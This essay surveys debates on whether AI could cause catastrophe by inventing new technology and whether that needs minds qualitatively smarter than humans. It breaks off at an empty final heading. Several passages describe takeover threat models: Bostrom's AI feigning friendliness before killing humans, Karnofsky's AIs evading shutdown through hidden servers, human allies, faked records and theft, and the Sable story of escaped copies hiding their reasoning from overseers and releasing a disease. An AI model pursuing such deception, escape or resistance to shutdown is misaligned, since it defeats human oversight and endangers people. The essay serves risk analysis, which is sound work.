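# New technology as a route to AI catastrophe, and whether it requires AI that is qualitatively smarter than people

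## How new technology could lead from AI to catastrophe, and two kinds of advantage

Some of the danger people see in artificial intelligence comes from other technologies it could help invent. An AI system that is good at science and engineering could make new technologies arrive sooner, a few of them perhaps as destructive as nuclear weapons or worse. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that AI might transform the world mainly by speeding up "one or more enormously powerful technologies", and that the damage in the wrong hands could be nearly limitless. People who take this idea seriously disagree about how capable the AI would have to be. Some expect the danger to come from systems that can solve problems no group of humans could. Others think machines about as good as skilled human researchers would be enough, if there were enough of them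 and they worked fast enough.

The route has several steps:

1. AI supplies much more research labour, meaning the thinking and planning that goes into research.
2. That labour produces a design for a powerful technology.
3. Someone tests the design and fixes what fails.
4. Someone produces the technology in a useful quantity.
5. Someone uses it to do enormous harm, or it gets out of hand.

"Someone" here could be an AI system, a state, a company or a small group. The first two steps mostly require thinking. Testing and production also require laboratories, materials, factories and time, and it is far from obvious how much greater intelligence would help with those steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a version in which a government-led national project first automates AI development, then uses the resulting AI to automate the development of whatever technologies would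 let the country dominate its rivals. The paper advises against this, partly because the AI development itself could go badly wrong.

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, set out the general argument with Nathan Young and Josh Hart in the group's *Arguments for AI x-risk from catastrophic tools* (2024). The argument has three premises: there appear to be technologies other than AI that would pose a risk to humanity if someone developed them, AI will markedly speed up their development, and AI will markedly widen access to them. The conclusion is that AI development poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.

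These premises are fairly easy to accept because they don't mention superhuman intelligence. But "markedly" is vague. It could mean a modest speed-up or a hundredfold one, which would call for very different levels of concern. The more detailed version about speed also relies on the easily missed premise that risks are more threatening when they come sooner. Without it, AI only changes when humanity meets a danger it would have met anyway. The premise looks plausible if treaties, detection systems and medical defences take a long time to build. It looks weaker if AI speeds those up too, which AI Impacts lists as a counterargument.

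AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes two more objections. Developing a catastrophic technology may not make anyone likely to deploy it, and technologies able to cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. These objections concern different steps, deployment and invention, so a person could accept one without the other.

### Who does the harm

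New technology from AI can lead to catastrophe in at least three ways. In the first, a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, uses the technology against people. In the second, people such as a terrorist group or a government seeking dominance use it to do harm deliberately. Grace and her colleagues also cover small groups that gain extreme destructive power, and destructive projects that until now would have needed many willing workers. In the third, nobody intends a catastrophe, but one results from an accident or from an arms race in which each side builds what it fears the other will build.

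The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in his talk *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that the debate has focused too much on AI escaping human control. He sees the basic danger as the power that such systems would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. He therefore thinks that people who find a rogue AI implausible dismiss the whole risk too quickly. Nielsen seems right that new technology could lead to catastrophe without AI escaping control. A misaligned AI may have to be much more capable than an AI working for a state to cause a catastrophe with the same invention, because a state already has laboratories, factories and an army, while a misaligned AI would have to get hold of such things or persuade someone to operate them.

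An AI could gain power without escaping. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, points out in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) that developers might give an AI control of a large corporation under competitive pressure. The AI might also stay formally confined and give advice that nobody dared to ignore.

Misaligned AI systems might be able to take control without inventing anything. Richard Ngo's series on artificial general intelligence, *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), contrasts two ways they could end up in control. A single system might gain power through technological breakthroughs and take over the world. Alternatively, several misaligned systems might gain influence within the existing economy by running more and more of it, until they were more powerful than both humans and the remaining aligned AIs. According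 to Ngo, which of these happens, if either does, depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, how tightly people constrain their deployment, and how well governments and firms coordinate.

Only the breakthrough scenario depends on new technology. In the economic scenario, AIs could take over by doing ordinary work well for a long time. The two could also combine, for example if an AI that controlled a profitable company paid for the laboratories it needed for a breakthrough.

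### Which technologies

Technologies differ in how much people already know about them. Some are known but restricted. For example, states guard the materials and much of the know-how for nuclear weapons. AI would not add a new technology in such cases, but it could help someone get past the restrictions. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person or group can achieve with AI than without it.

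People have described other technologies, and perhaps argued about whether physics permits them, but have not built a working version. AI Impacts gives molecular nanotechnology (roughly, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) and engineered plagues as examples of dangers people already foresee. There are also technologies nobody has thought of, and evidence about these is necessarily indirect. Grace and her colleagues argue that since there are some concrete examples, there are likely others, perhaps new kinds of weapon, computer attack or psychological manipulation. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many other dangers there are or how hard they are to find.

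From here on, "novel technology" means technology that does not yet exist in working form, even if someone has foreseen it. This excludes known but restricted technologies. The premise about speed mostly concerns novel technologies, while the premise about access also concerns restricted ones.

A technology can be partly foreseen. AI Impacts cites the physicist Leo Szilard, who realised in 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible, five years before the discovery of fission, the process that would make it work. The group suggests that a large surge of intelligent effort might uncover several potentially world-ending technologies in quick succession.

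The same example shows that whether a technology has been foreseen does not settle whether developing it takes only hard work or a mind beyond ours. Every weapon humans have built was unforeseen at some point, and humans thought of it. The fact that nobody has conceived of a technology today is therefore weak evidence that no human could.

### How much power the technology would have to confer

Writers on AI risk often describe the goal of a takeover as a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and the paper *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes his definition of it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The paper treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps. In principle, an AI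 or a government could have the ability to dominate the world and not use it.

The advantage also depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) applies the point to AI, arguing that a very advanced system might give its owner a decisive advantage over rivals using today's AI, but not over rivals whose AI is only slightly behind.

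A catastrophe does not require world domination, so Sotala adds the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to put human society at risk of a catastrophe. He defines a catastrophic risk as one that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. An attacker that killed a large part of humanity and was destroyed in the retaliation would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

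This lower standard changes when one should expect an attack. An AI whose only aim is to rule has reason to wait until it is nearly sure to win. But Sotala observes that if several AIs each fear that another will move first, any of them might act early, even with poor odds, because waiting would make the odds worse. Such an attempt could fail as a takeover and still kill hundreds of millions of people. A major advantage could also require much less advanced technology, because destruction doesn't require holding off every later challenger, as ruling does.

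### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together perform far better across many general domains than anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

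Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, used baking as a comparison in *Superintelligence 5*, her notes on the chapter. A better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones.

Speed alone can be a large advantage. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes a passage in which Bostrom imagines an emulation, a human mind copied into software, running a million times faster than the original and completing a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is correct (a millionth of a thousand years is a little under nine hours), but the claim covers only intellectual work. A month-long experiment would still take a month, which would feel to such a mind like more than 80,000 years.

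Ten copies of a worker may get less done than one worker at ten times the speed, because someone has to divide the task and the copies have to keep each other informed. In *Superintelligence 5*, Grace gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working ten times faster finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side may be only a bit quicker than one. She tentatively concludes that a fast single mind could do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything.

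A *quantitative gap* is an advantage AI has over people in speed, number of copies or cost, at tasks that skilled humans can also do. A *qualitative gap* is an advantage that lets AI solve problems no group of humans could solve in practice, even with much more time. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence of any one form could eventually build the others, so a quantitative gap might lead to a qualitative one. The distinction still matters because a catastrophe could happen before it does.

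The definitions provide a working test for anything an AI has done or is predicted to do. If a large enough team of skilled humans could have done it, given enough time, the AI's advantage on that task is quantitative. For example, an AI that does a thousand years of thinking in a day has a quantitative advantage, at least where the work divides well, because a thousand researchers could put in the same hours in a year.

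The test then depends on what "large enough" and "enough time" mean, and an old objection seems to defeat it entirely. The Church–Turing thesis, in a common formulation from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), is that a Turing machine, an idealised computer that follows simple rules one step at a time, can carry out every effective computation. A person with enough paper can follow the same rules by hand. If an AI system is a program, then a sufficiently patient human could carry out whatever it computes, and no gap would ever count as qualitative.

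The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument in *The Beginning of Infinity*, in a passage that *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that our brains might be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory. Deutsch replied that if our brains lack only speed and memory, we can make up for that with computers, as people long did with pencil and paper.

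This is hard to fault as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it helps much less in practice. Suppose a machine performs a million billion simple steps a second. A million people, each doing one step a second without sleep or error, would need over a hundred thousand years to reproduce an hour of its work. They would also need the program, and being able to follow it doesn't mean they could have come up with the idea behind it. They could carry out every step of a calculation that produced a new weapon design without understanding any of it.

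In a reply to *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one reader makes the general point that humans have finite memories and cannot reload their brains. These limits of quantity restrict which theories humans can entertain, and so amount to a limit of quality.

So the test needs limits on the human team's size and time. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) supplies a limit on size. It counts a system as superintelligent only if it exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks, and it compares the system with the best that a well-coordinated group drawn from the entire human population could achieve. But a system could meet that standard largely by being fast. Isolating a qualitative gap requires also giving the human team more time, perhaps decades or a few centuries, and ordinary computers and instruments, but not the AI being compared. The exact limit is a judgement call,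 and some cases will stay unclear, such as a task that would take all the world's chemists four hundred years.

### Enough, or necessary

Two claims about AI that is qualitatively smarter than people are easily confused. The first is that such AI would be sufficient for a catastrophe through new technology, because an AI that far beyond us with bad aims or bad owners would find a way to cause one. The second is that such AI is necessary, so that new technology could not lead from AI to catastrophe without it. A person can believe either claim without the other. The disagreement here is about the second claim, and descriptions of what a godlike AI could invent have almost no bearing on it.

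Sotala criticizes earlier writing on AI risk for a similar slide. Writers studied superintelligence because they assumed it would have the abilities needed to take over the world. He argues that an AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, and might not count as superintelligent. He calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) likewise holds that superiority in a few strategic domains is enough. Joe Carlsmith sets a similar bar in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where the dangerous systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, strategy or persuasion.

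These arguments show that an AI need not be better than people at everything. They don't quite show that a qualitative gap is unnecessary, since a narrow AI might still need to do something in its field that no human team could. Carlsmith's bar is outperforming the best individual researcher, which falls well short of outperforming every possible team, so a system with only a quantitative gap could meet it. Sotala adds that whoever controls a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. That is true, but nuclear weapons already exist. The harder question is whether ordinary intelligence in very large amounts could invent the next such weapon quickly enough to matter.

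Whether AI must be qualitatively smarter than people may also depend on the outcome in question. Someone could consistently hold that a misaligned AI starting with no resources would need a qualitative gap to gain a decisive strategic advantage, but that a government with a large quantitative gap could gain a major one.

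## The view that the danger comes from minds qualitatively beyond ours

Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have made the best-known case that AI will become far smarter than people and that humanity could then lose control of its future. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, and Soares is its president. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for an international ban on further AI progress. All three writers argue, in much the same way, that a superintelligence would be a far better inventor than we are, so it would end up with weapons and industry that we could neither match nor foresee.

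Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), which shares its title with his later book, gives the simplest version of the argument. Humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, not their muscles or teeth. Human brains have produced every invention so far, and brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. A machine that vastly outperformed the best human minds in every significant field would, by definition, be much better at inventing. Bostrom expected such a machine to quickly develop all sorts of theoretically possible technologies, including molecular manufacturing, self-replicating space probes and "weapons of all kinds". He counts creativity, social intuition and wisdom as part of intelligence, as well as skill at exams.

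He writes that the most obvious advantage of machines is speed. Better mental architectures and learning algorithms might matter even more, but they are harder to predict. This is awkward for the view because it depends on qualitative advantages, which people know less about than the quantitative ones they can measure, such as speed and ease of copying.

### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's book is more specific about what a dangerous AI would be good at. Grace's notes on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, list six "superpowers" that might be particularly important for an AI trying to take control of the world:

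- intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence
- strategizing, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance and space transport
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on the takeover

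Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation. An AI that designed better drones than any one company would fall well short of having a superpower in technology research. It would have to outdo all the world's laboratories, firms and armies together, which would have AI tools of their own.

Technology research matters especially here because an AI that was good enough at it could make things that no defender had prepared for, whereas most of the other superpowers give an AI control over people and machines that already exist. An AI also might not need to start with all six superpowers, since one that was very good at AI research could build its own social skills.

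In the takeover Bostrom describes, the AI improves itself in a runaway process and acquires whichever superpowers it still lacks. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing the humans to remove opposition. If it did its weapons research during the secret phase, people might first learn of a new weapon when the AI used it.

The definition of a superpower specifies how much research an AI must be able to do, but not what kind. A system could meet it by doing ordinary research faster than everyone else combined, which would be a quantitative gap. Bostrom's reasons for expecting a qualitative gap as well come largely from comparing humans with other animals.

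### The comparison with chimpanzees

We can imagine a quality superintelligence by thinking of people who lack a particular mental ability. Some people who function normally in other ways can't recognise a simple tune, which Bostrom takes as a sign that the skill depends on specialised circuits in the brain. *Superintelligence 5* makes the related point that machines could have powerful dedicated software, comparable to our visual system, for subjects where we rely on slow general reasoning. An AI might see what is wrong with an engine design as easily as we see that a chair is upside down.

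Another argument for this view compares humans with apes. Human brains are not enormously different from chimpanzee brains, but only humans have built cities and spacecraft. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom observes that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and suggests that humanity's fate might come to depend on machines in the same way. Yudkowsky used the chimpanzee comparison in 2017 against the AI researcher François Chollet. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* cites that exchange and calls the analogy "pretty compelling" before questioning it.

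The comparison with chimpanzees is meant to show that intelligence is useful and also that greater numbers can't always make up for a lack of it. Adding more chimpanzees wouldn't have closed the gap between them and us. It is hard to believe that a billion of them could build a rocket, even in a million years. Company does seem to help them a little. Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues (2026) report in *Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* that chimpanzees prepare for alternative outcomes without prompting, and do so more in a collective context. Still, some problems seem to require a different kind of mind, rather than more minds of the old kind. An AI that stood to us as we stand to chimpanzees would be separated from us by a qualitative gap in this sense.

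The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, objects that Bostrom considers only one step in a long history of brain growth. Brains had already grown much more before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might be to us as a human is to a mouse, or as an elephant is to a mouse, and elephants don't rule mice even though they are presumably much smarter.

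Davis is right that power does not rise in proportion to intelligence. The history he describes looks more like a threshold, where bigger brains made little difference until some ability appeared, and then made an enormous one. Readers discussing Bostrom's chapter suggested several candidates for this ability, including using symbols, nesting one idea inside another, and sharing intentions. If the ability is all-or-nothing, as Deutsch's argument implies, humans already have it, and an AI could surpass us only in speed or memory. If there is another threshold above us, an AI could cross it. We can't tell which is true from the chimpanzee comparison, because it is only evidence of a threshold below us.

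### Did individual intelligence make humans powerful?

A second objection is that the comparison misidentifies the source of human power. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that humans are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate small discoveries. She writes that a lone human-level mind gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an American of ordinary intelligence alive today. Fetching a pot of water could take Alice a whole day, whereas Bob can order drinks from other continents. Bob's power comes mostly from other people's intelligence. He also benefits from better coordination, through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice had only occasional meetings of tribes.

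Within one society, too, intelligence does not seem to turn easily into power. Grace notes that geniuses today live much like everyone else, and that people with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. One would expect a larger difference if intelligence easily brought power.

Grace's argument applies directly to inventing weapons. The Manhattan Project needed about a hundred thousand people and several years to build the first atomic bombs, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists who ever lived, working on it. She concludes that people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to produce somewhat better weapons than ours are comparing it with a person when they should be comparing it with a society, an error of roughly a hundred thousandfold.

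In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020) observes that humans gained their great advantage over chimpanzees gradually, long after the two lines of ancestors split, and that progress has sped up in recent centuries as science accumulated. He also notes that modern humans can describe any future intelligence in physical and computational terms, whereas chimpanzees have no comparable understanding of us. This second difference may not help us much, since people can know that a machine obeys physics without knowing what it will invent.

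Bostrom had anticipated part of this. He accepted that technological civilisation depends on collective intelligence, but denied that all distinctively human abilities do. His example was small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, whose members have skills far beyond those of any ape without being part of a large modern society. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* similarly noted that people had already spread over the planet in the Old Stone Age, which chimpanzees never did.

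This reply shows that something about human brains matters. It is weaker evidence that isolated minds are powerful, and Bostrom concedes in a footnote that the evidence is hard to interpret. A band of thirty people has inherited its language, tools and knowledge of plants from thousands of earlier people, so it isn't isolated from the past. No such band has built a rocket either. These bands seem to have the brains that a technological civilisation needs, but they don't have one, which is about what Grace would predict.

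Perhaps the two causes can't be cleanly separated. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of Bostrom's book, suggests that our ancestors became individually intelligent because they needed to model each other to plan together. Better brains then allowed more complex societies, which rewarded better brains. On this account, building a civilisation took both better brains than chimpanzees have and a larger number of people.

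Grace's objection is quite strong against the idea that one system slightly cleverer than a person would quickly out-invent the world. It is much weaker against a system far more intelligent than people, and it doesn't apply to Bostrom's definition of a superpower, which already compares the AI with the whole of civilisation. In a brief reply to her essay, Soares cited ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells, as evidence that there are great powers we lack only because we don't understand enough. He also denied that humans can combine into a superintelligent corporation.

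But Grace also guesses that AI systems will easily do better than humans at absorbing what humanity has written down and at coordinating with each other. If shared knowledge is what made humans powerful, then machines that share it better could become very powerful too. Bostrom's 2009 essay describes how each new copy of a machine mind could begin with everything its predecessors had learned. AI could then still overpower us, but the danger would come largely from many minds pooling their work, which need not involve minds qualitatively smarter than ours.

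### Technologies nobody can name

People who doubt the danger often ask what exactly a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky and Soares give examples, but they don't think the danger depends on any of them. They expect that a superintelligence would use some technologies that no human could name in advance.

They make the point with a parable, which Scott Alexander quotes in his review of the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Two million years ago, some gods are playing a game in which each sponsors a kind of living thing. The god of the hominids says he has nearly won. The others can't see how, since his creatures have no claws, armour or poison. When he predicts that hominids will walk on the Moon, the redwood-god objects that nothing in an ape's metabolism produces rocket fuel, and that the ape will stay on the ground however hard it thinks.

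The redwood-god is right that leaving the Earth takes fuel and a hard shell, but he wrongly assumes that a creature must grow these things in its own body. He concludes that there is no route because none of the routes he knows would work.

This also gives Yudkowsky and Soares an answer to the charge that their argument is science fiction. *We'd Lose*, the online supplement to the sixth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents the charge as a complaint about "impossible sci-fi technology" and a reminder that even a superintelligence can't break the laws of physics. Their argument doesn't require it to, since the apes in the parable also reach the Moon without breaking those laws, by a route the other gods had never considered. The supplement then discusses some technologies that an advanced AI might realistically develop, but supporters of the argument say it doesn't depend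 on any of them, including nanotechnology.

It can be reasonable to predict a defeat without predicting how it will happen. An amateur playing a leading chess program can be sure of losing but can't say which moves will do it, because anyone who could reliably predict the program's moves could play as well as it does. Similarly, if an inventor really were much better than people, nobody could meet a demand to know exactly how it would win.

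But the amateur is confident because chess programs have beaten people countless times, which shows that play far above the human level is possible. We have no similar evidence for technology, and nobody knows how far beyond ours it could be. Grace calls this the question of headroom. Some tasks have little headroom. Forks are already about as good as they can get, and she doubts that AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people do, because the weather is chaotic. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall but says that this isn't obvious. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* records the opposite position, that human intelligence already covers most of what intelligence can do and that there are no "secret paths" to unprecedented abilities.

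The parable shows that failing to think of a route is poor evidence that there isn't one, but it gives no reason to think that there are more routes to find. The history of science does give one, since people have repeatedly been surprised by what turned out to be possible. Conflict may also require less room for improvement than most tasks, because a weapon only has to beat the other side's defence.

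The parable's timescale is another weak point. The hominid-god asks for two million years, and his creatures spend almost all of that time without rockets, or even writing. So the parable supports the claim that intelligence eventually leads to surprising technology, but not that it does so quickly enough to take opponents by surprise. Yudkowsky does believe it could be quick. In an earlier statement of his view, he expected AI capability to jump within weeks or hours, to the point where an AI could soon deliver advances that would take humans decades.

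Alexander has a different complaint about science fiction. In the story in the middle of the book, a misaligned AI called Sable wins through a long series of dramatic twists. He finds the twists unnecessary, and thinks the story relies too heavily on an invented method that lets Sable become much smarter whenever it runs on more chips. He argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a sudden jump is likely, it is their main disagreement with everyone else, and they should have spent more time defending it. His complaint seems fair, because a story with an invented technique and many twists is a poor way to persuade someone who already suspects the subject is fiction, even if Yudkowsky and Soares offer it only as an example.

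### The charge that nothing could test the account

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who work at the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions about future superintelligent systems but no testable ones about the systems that come before them. They aim this criticism mostly at the claim that training will give AI alien goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts six kinds of bad behaviour seen in existing models, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and his co-authors reply that all six are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human-like goals better.

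The charge could also apply to predictions about technology. At one point in the book, Yudkowsky and Soares write of an AI inventing new kinds of biotechnology, and add "or whatever else it would do". No failed experiment could count against such an open-ended prediction, because there is always something else the AI might do.

One commenter on the EA Forum copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objects to the insistence that only empirical evidence should count. The objection has some merit, since people have to make decisions about things that have never happened. The opposing view is also hard to test in advance. Someone who expects AI to surpass humans without disaster and someone who expects disaster only after that point may agree about everything they will see until then, so neither could prove the other wrong beforehand.

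But that doesn't justify great confidence on either side. Alexander puts MIRI's estimate of the chance that AI wipes out humanity at around 95 to 99 per cent, though he notes that its members are cagey about the figure. A claim that is hard to check may well be true, but being that sure of it would require very strong arguments, and an analogy with a single past transition between species is not strong enough.

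The claim about invention is easier to test than the claim about goals, because we can check what AI has invented. If AI is going to become qualitatively smarter than people, it should at some point start to solve problems that large groups of experts have long failed to solve, and to produce designs that work for reasons the experts struggle to understand. If AI made research faster and cheaper for many years without doing these things, that would count against the view, though it wouldn't refute it.

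Barnett and colleagues also dispute the sharp line that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They argue that there is a large continuum between being powerless and being able to take over the world. Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer everyone either. They say AIs will also pass through this middle region, where people can notice and correct problems. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, likewise replies to Yudkowsky that less capable systems will come first. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that slow growth does little to help a person who enslaves young dragons, because the mature dragons will still roast him. Slow growth in AI capabilities would help if weaker systems failed in the same ways as stronger ones, but it would help much less if a system behaved well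 only for as long as it was too weak to win.

### Whether they think a qualitative gap is necessary

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bostrom all hold that minds far beyond ours are possible and that such a mind with the wrong goals would be enough to cause a catastrophe. None of them seems to claim that a catastrophe requires such a mind. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a formal outline of the book's central argument, includes the premise that an early superintelligence could bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control, and concludes that catastrophe is a plausible default result of a superintelligence explosion. The outline leaves open what weaker systems might do.

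Bostrom thinks that an actor with human-level intelligence could take over much of the reachable universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks and unopposed. So on his view an AI needs superpowers mainly because somebody will oppose it, and how much more capable than us it has to be depends on how capable its opponents are.

In the Sable story, as retold on Astral Codex Ten, an AI also gains power before it becomes fully superintelligent. Copies of Sable escape, steal cryptocurrency to pay for computing power, and set up robot factories and laboratories. Sable puts off making itself fully superintelligent because it can't yet be sure that a smarter successor would share its goals. Even without full superintelligence, it releases a disease that leaves society dependent on AI for treatments, and people hand over more and more computing power and more of the economy. Sable becomes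 fully superintelligent only after that, and then stops needing humans once it has either automated factories or nanotechnology, whichever is ready first.

Even in the Sable scenario, a global disaster is well under way before the AI is as smart as it will become, and the AI could win through factories alone. Sable may already have some qualitative advantage by then, since it has learned to think in a way its overseers don't detect. Yudkowsky's earlier prediction is more revealing, because advances that "would take humans decades" are ones humans could make given enough time. By the test used here, an AI that delivered them in a few weeks would have shown only a quantitative advantage.

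Yudkowsky and Soares need the qualitative gap mainly to support their near-certainty. If an AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond chimpanzees, it would hardly matter which defences people had built or how many allies they had. If the gap were only quantitative, these things could decide the outcome, and a figure like 95 per cent would be much harder to defend. A Lawfare review of their book lists questions they have not conclusively settled, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

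## The view that human-level AI in large numbers is enough

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI could defeat humanity, meaning kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, without being any smarter than people. Karnofsky summarises Bostrom's argument about cognitive superpowers but doesn't think the danger relies on it. He thinks machines with roughly human abilities would be dangerous enough if they came to outnumber us and control more resources.

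Karnofsky considers who would win if "for some weird reason" people kept building AIs that work together to overthrow humanity. He leaves aside why the AIs would attack. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. We would have good reason to worry about those humans even if none was a genius.

### Counting the copies

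Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it. A company that has just trained a human-level AI could therefore use the same amount of computation to run a very large number of copies.

Karnofsky estimates how many with figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the brain. He imagines that such an AI arrives around 2036 and can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ basic arithmetical operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second:

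10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used to train a human-level AI could run roughly 300 million copies of it for a year. Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion, so the copies would equal roughly 5 to 10 per cent of it. They would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than a hundred to one.

If anything, this comparison understates how much work the copies could do. A copy running nonstop would work about 8,760 hours a year, more than four times as many as a full-time employee. 300 million copies would therefore work as many hours as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

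The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computation used for training to the computation needed to run each copy, and both figures are very uncertain. If each copy took ten times as much computation to run, there would be 30 million of them. Cotra's central estimate of the computation needed to run a copy was ten times Karnofsky's figure, but Karnofsky says that using her central estimates throughout would give more copies, because the training figure would rise by even more. If human-level AI took less computation to train, its developer would have fewer copies at first, although more developers could then afford to train it.

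Karnofsky treats the 300 million as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and they could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks their number could quickly grow into the billions.

### From numbers to power

Karnofsky accepts that a takeover would be harder because people could switch off the servers, and in an appendix he describes how AIs might get around this. They would need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property where they could safely run servers and factories. Human allies might rent it for them, or the AIs might secretly use a company's servers while appearing to do their jobs. A headquarters could eventually become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

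| Step | How AIs might take it | Does it need novel technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Trading, skilled remote work, selling inventions | No |
| Safe premises | Human allies, threats, faked records | No |
| Weapons research | Developing extremely powerful weapons | Yes, unless the weapons already exist |
| Production | Building robots, drones and other equipment | No, if the designs already exist |
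| Seizing equipment | Breaking into the computers that control it | No |

Karnofsky describes weapons research as one of several ways the AIs could win. They could also build overwhelming amounts of ordinary military equipment, or take control of everyone else's. He therefore makes a stronger case that human-level AI could cause a catastrophe than that it could invent new weapons to do so. He claims that a large enough population of AIs could develop the military technology and equipment to overpower civilisation, but he gives little argument that they could invent the technology, and he admits that it is hard to say how quickly the copies could do so. Hundreds of millions of extra scientists would presumably discover a great deal, though each additional one might contribute less than the last. Their inventions would show only a quantitative gap, because the AIs are assumed to be no more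 able than people.

Keeping AI scarce might not prevent this. If people deliberately ran only a few human-level AIs, there would be a lot of spare computing power that could run more. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". A single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, recruit allies and start earning money to rent servers.

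### Which dangerous systems would come first

Yudkowsky often describes an AI that easily builds nanotechnology and overpowers people in one stroke. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano accepts that this would happen if somebody were magically given an extraordinarily powerful AI and failed to align it. But he thinks it is very unlikely in practice, because by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AI systems would either have killed people "in more boring ways" or have radically advanced human research.

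One of his reasons is that developers constantly train AI to produce impressive results, so training would weed out a system that hid its abilities. Before any AI could develop nanotechnology, another would have done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to improve itself through ordinary research and to get better at this gradually. Early systems would probably learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine these skills in large projects that at first involved many people, which seems closer to how a growing research organisation works than to how a lone genius does.

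If Christiano is right, the first serious danger doesn't require AI that is qualitatively smarter than people. An AI that could invent exotic weapons would face people with much better technology than today's, so it might need to be more capable than Yudkowsky's stories suggest.

However, the order matters less if AI progresses quickly. Christiano expects AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within years, perhaps months. He also sees no strong technological hurdle around the human level. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* includes the point that gradual, predictable improvement could still end in a jump to superintelligence. If human-level systems existed for only a few months before that jump, they would have little time to cause a catastrophe or to strengthen our defences.

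Christiano acknowledges that he states most of these disagreements without much argument. He thinks it is much more likely that AI systems will deliberately disempower humanity than that humanity will destroy itself with physical technologies, and he does not consider new weapons the main danger.

### Paying for the copies

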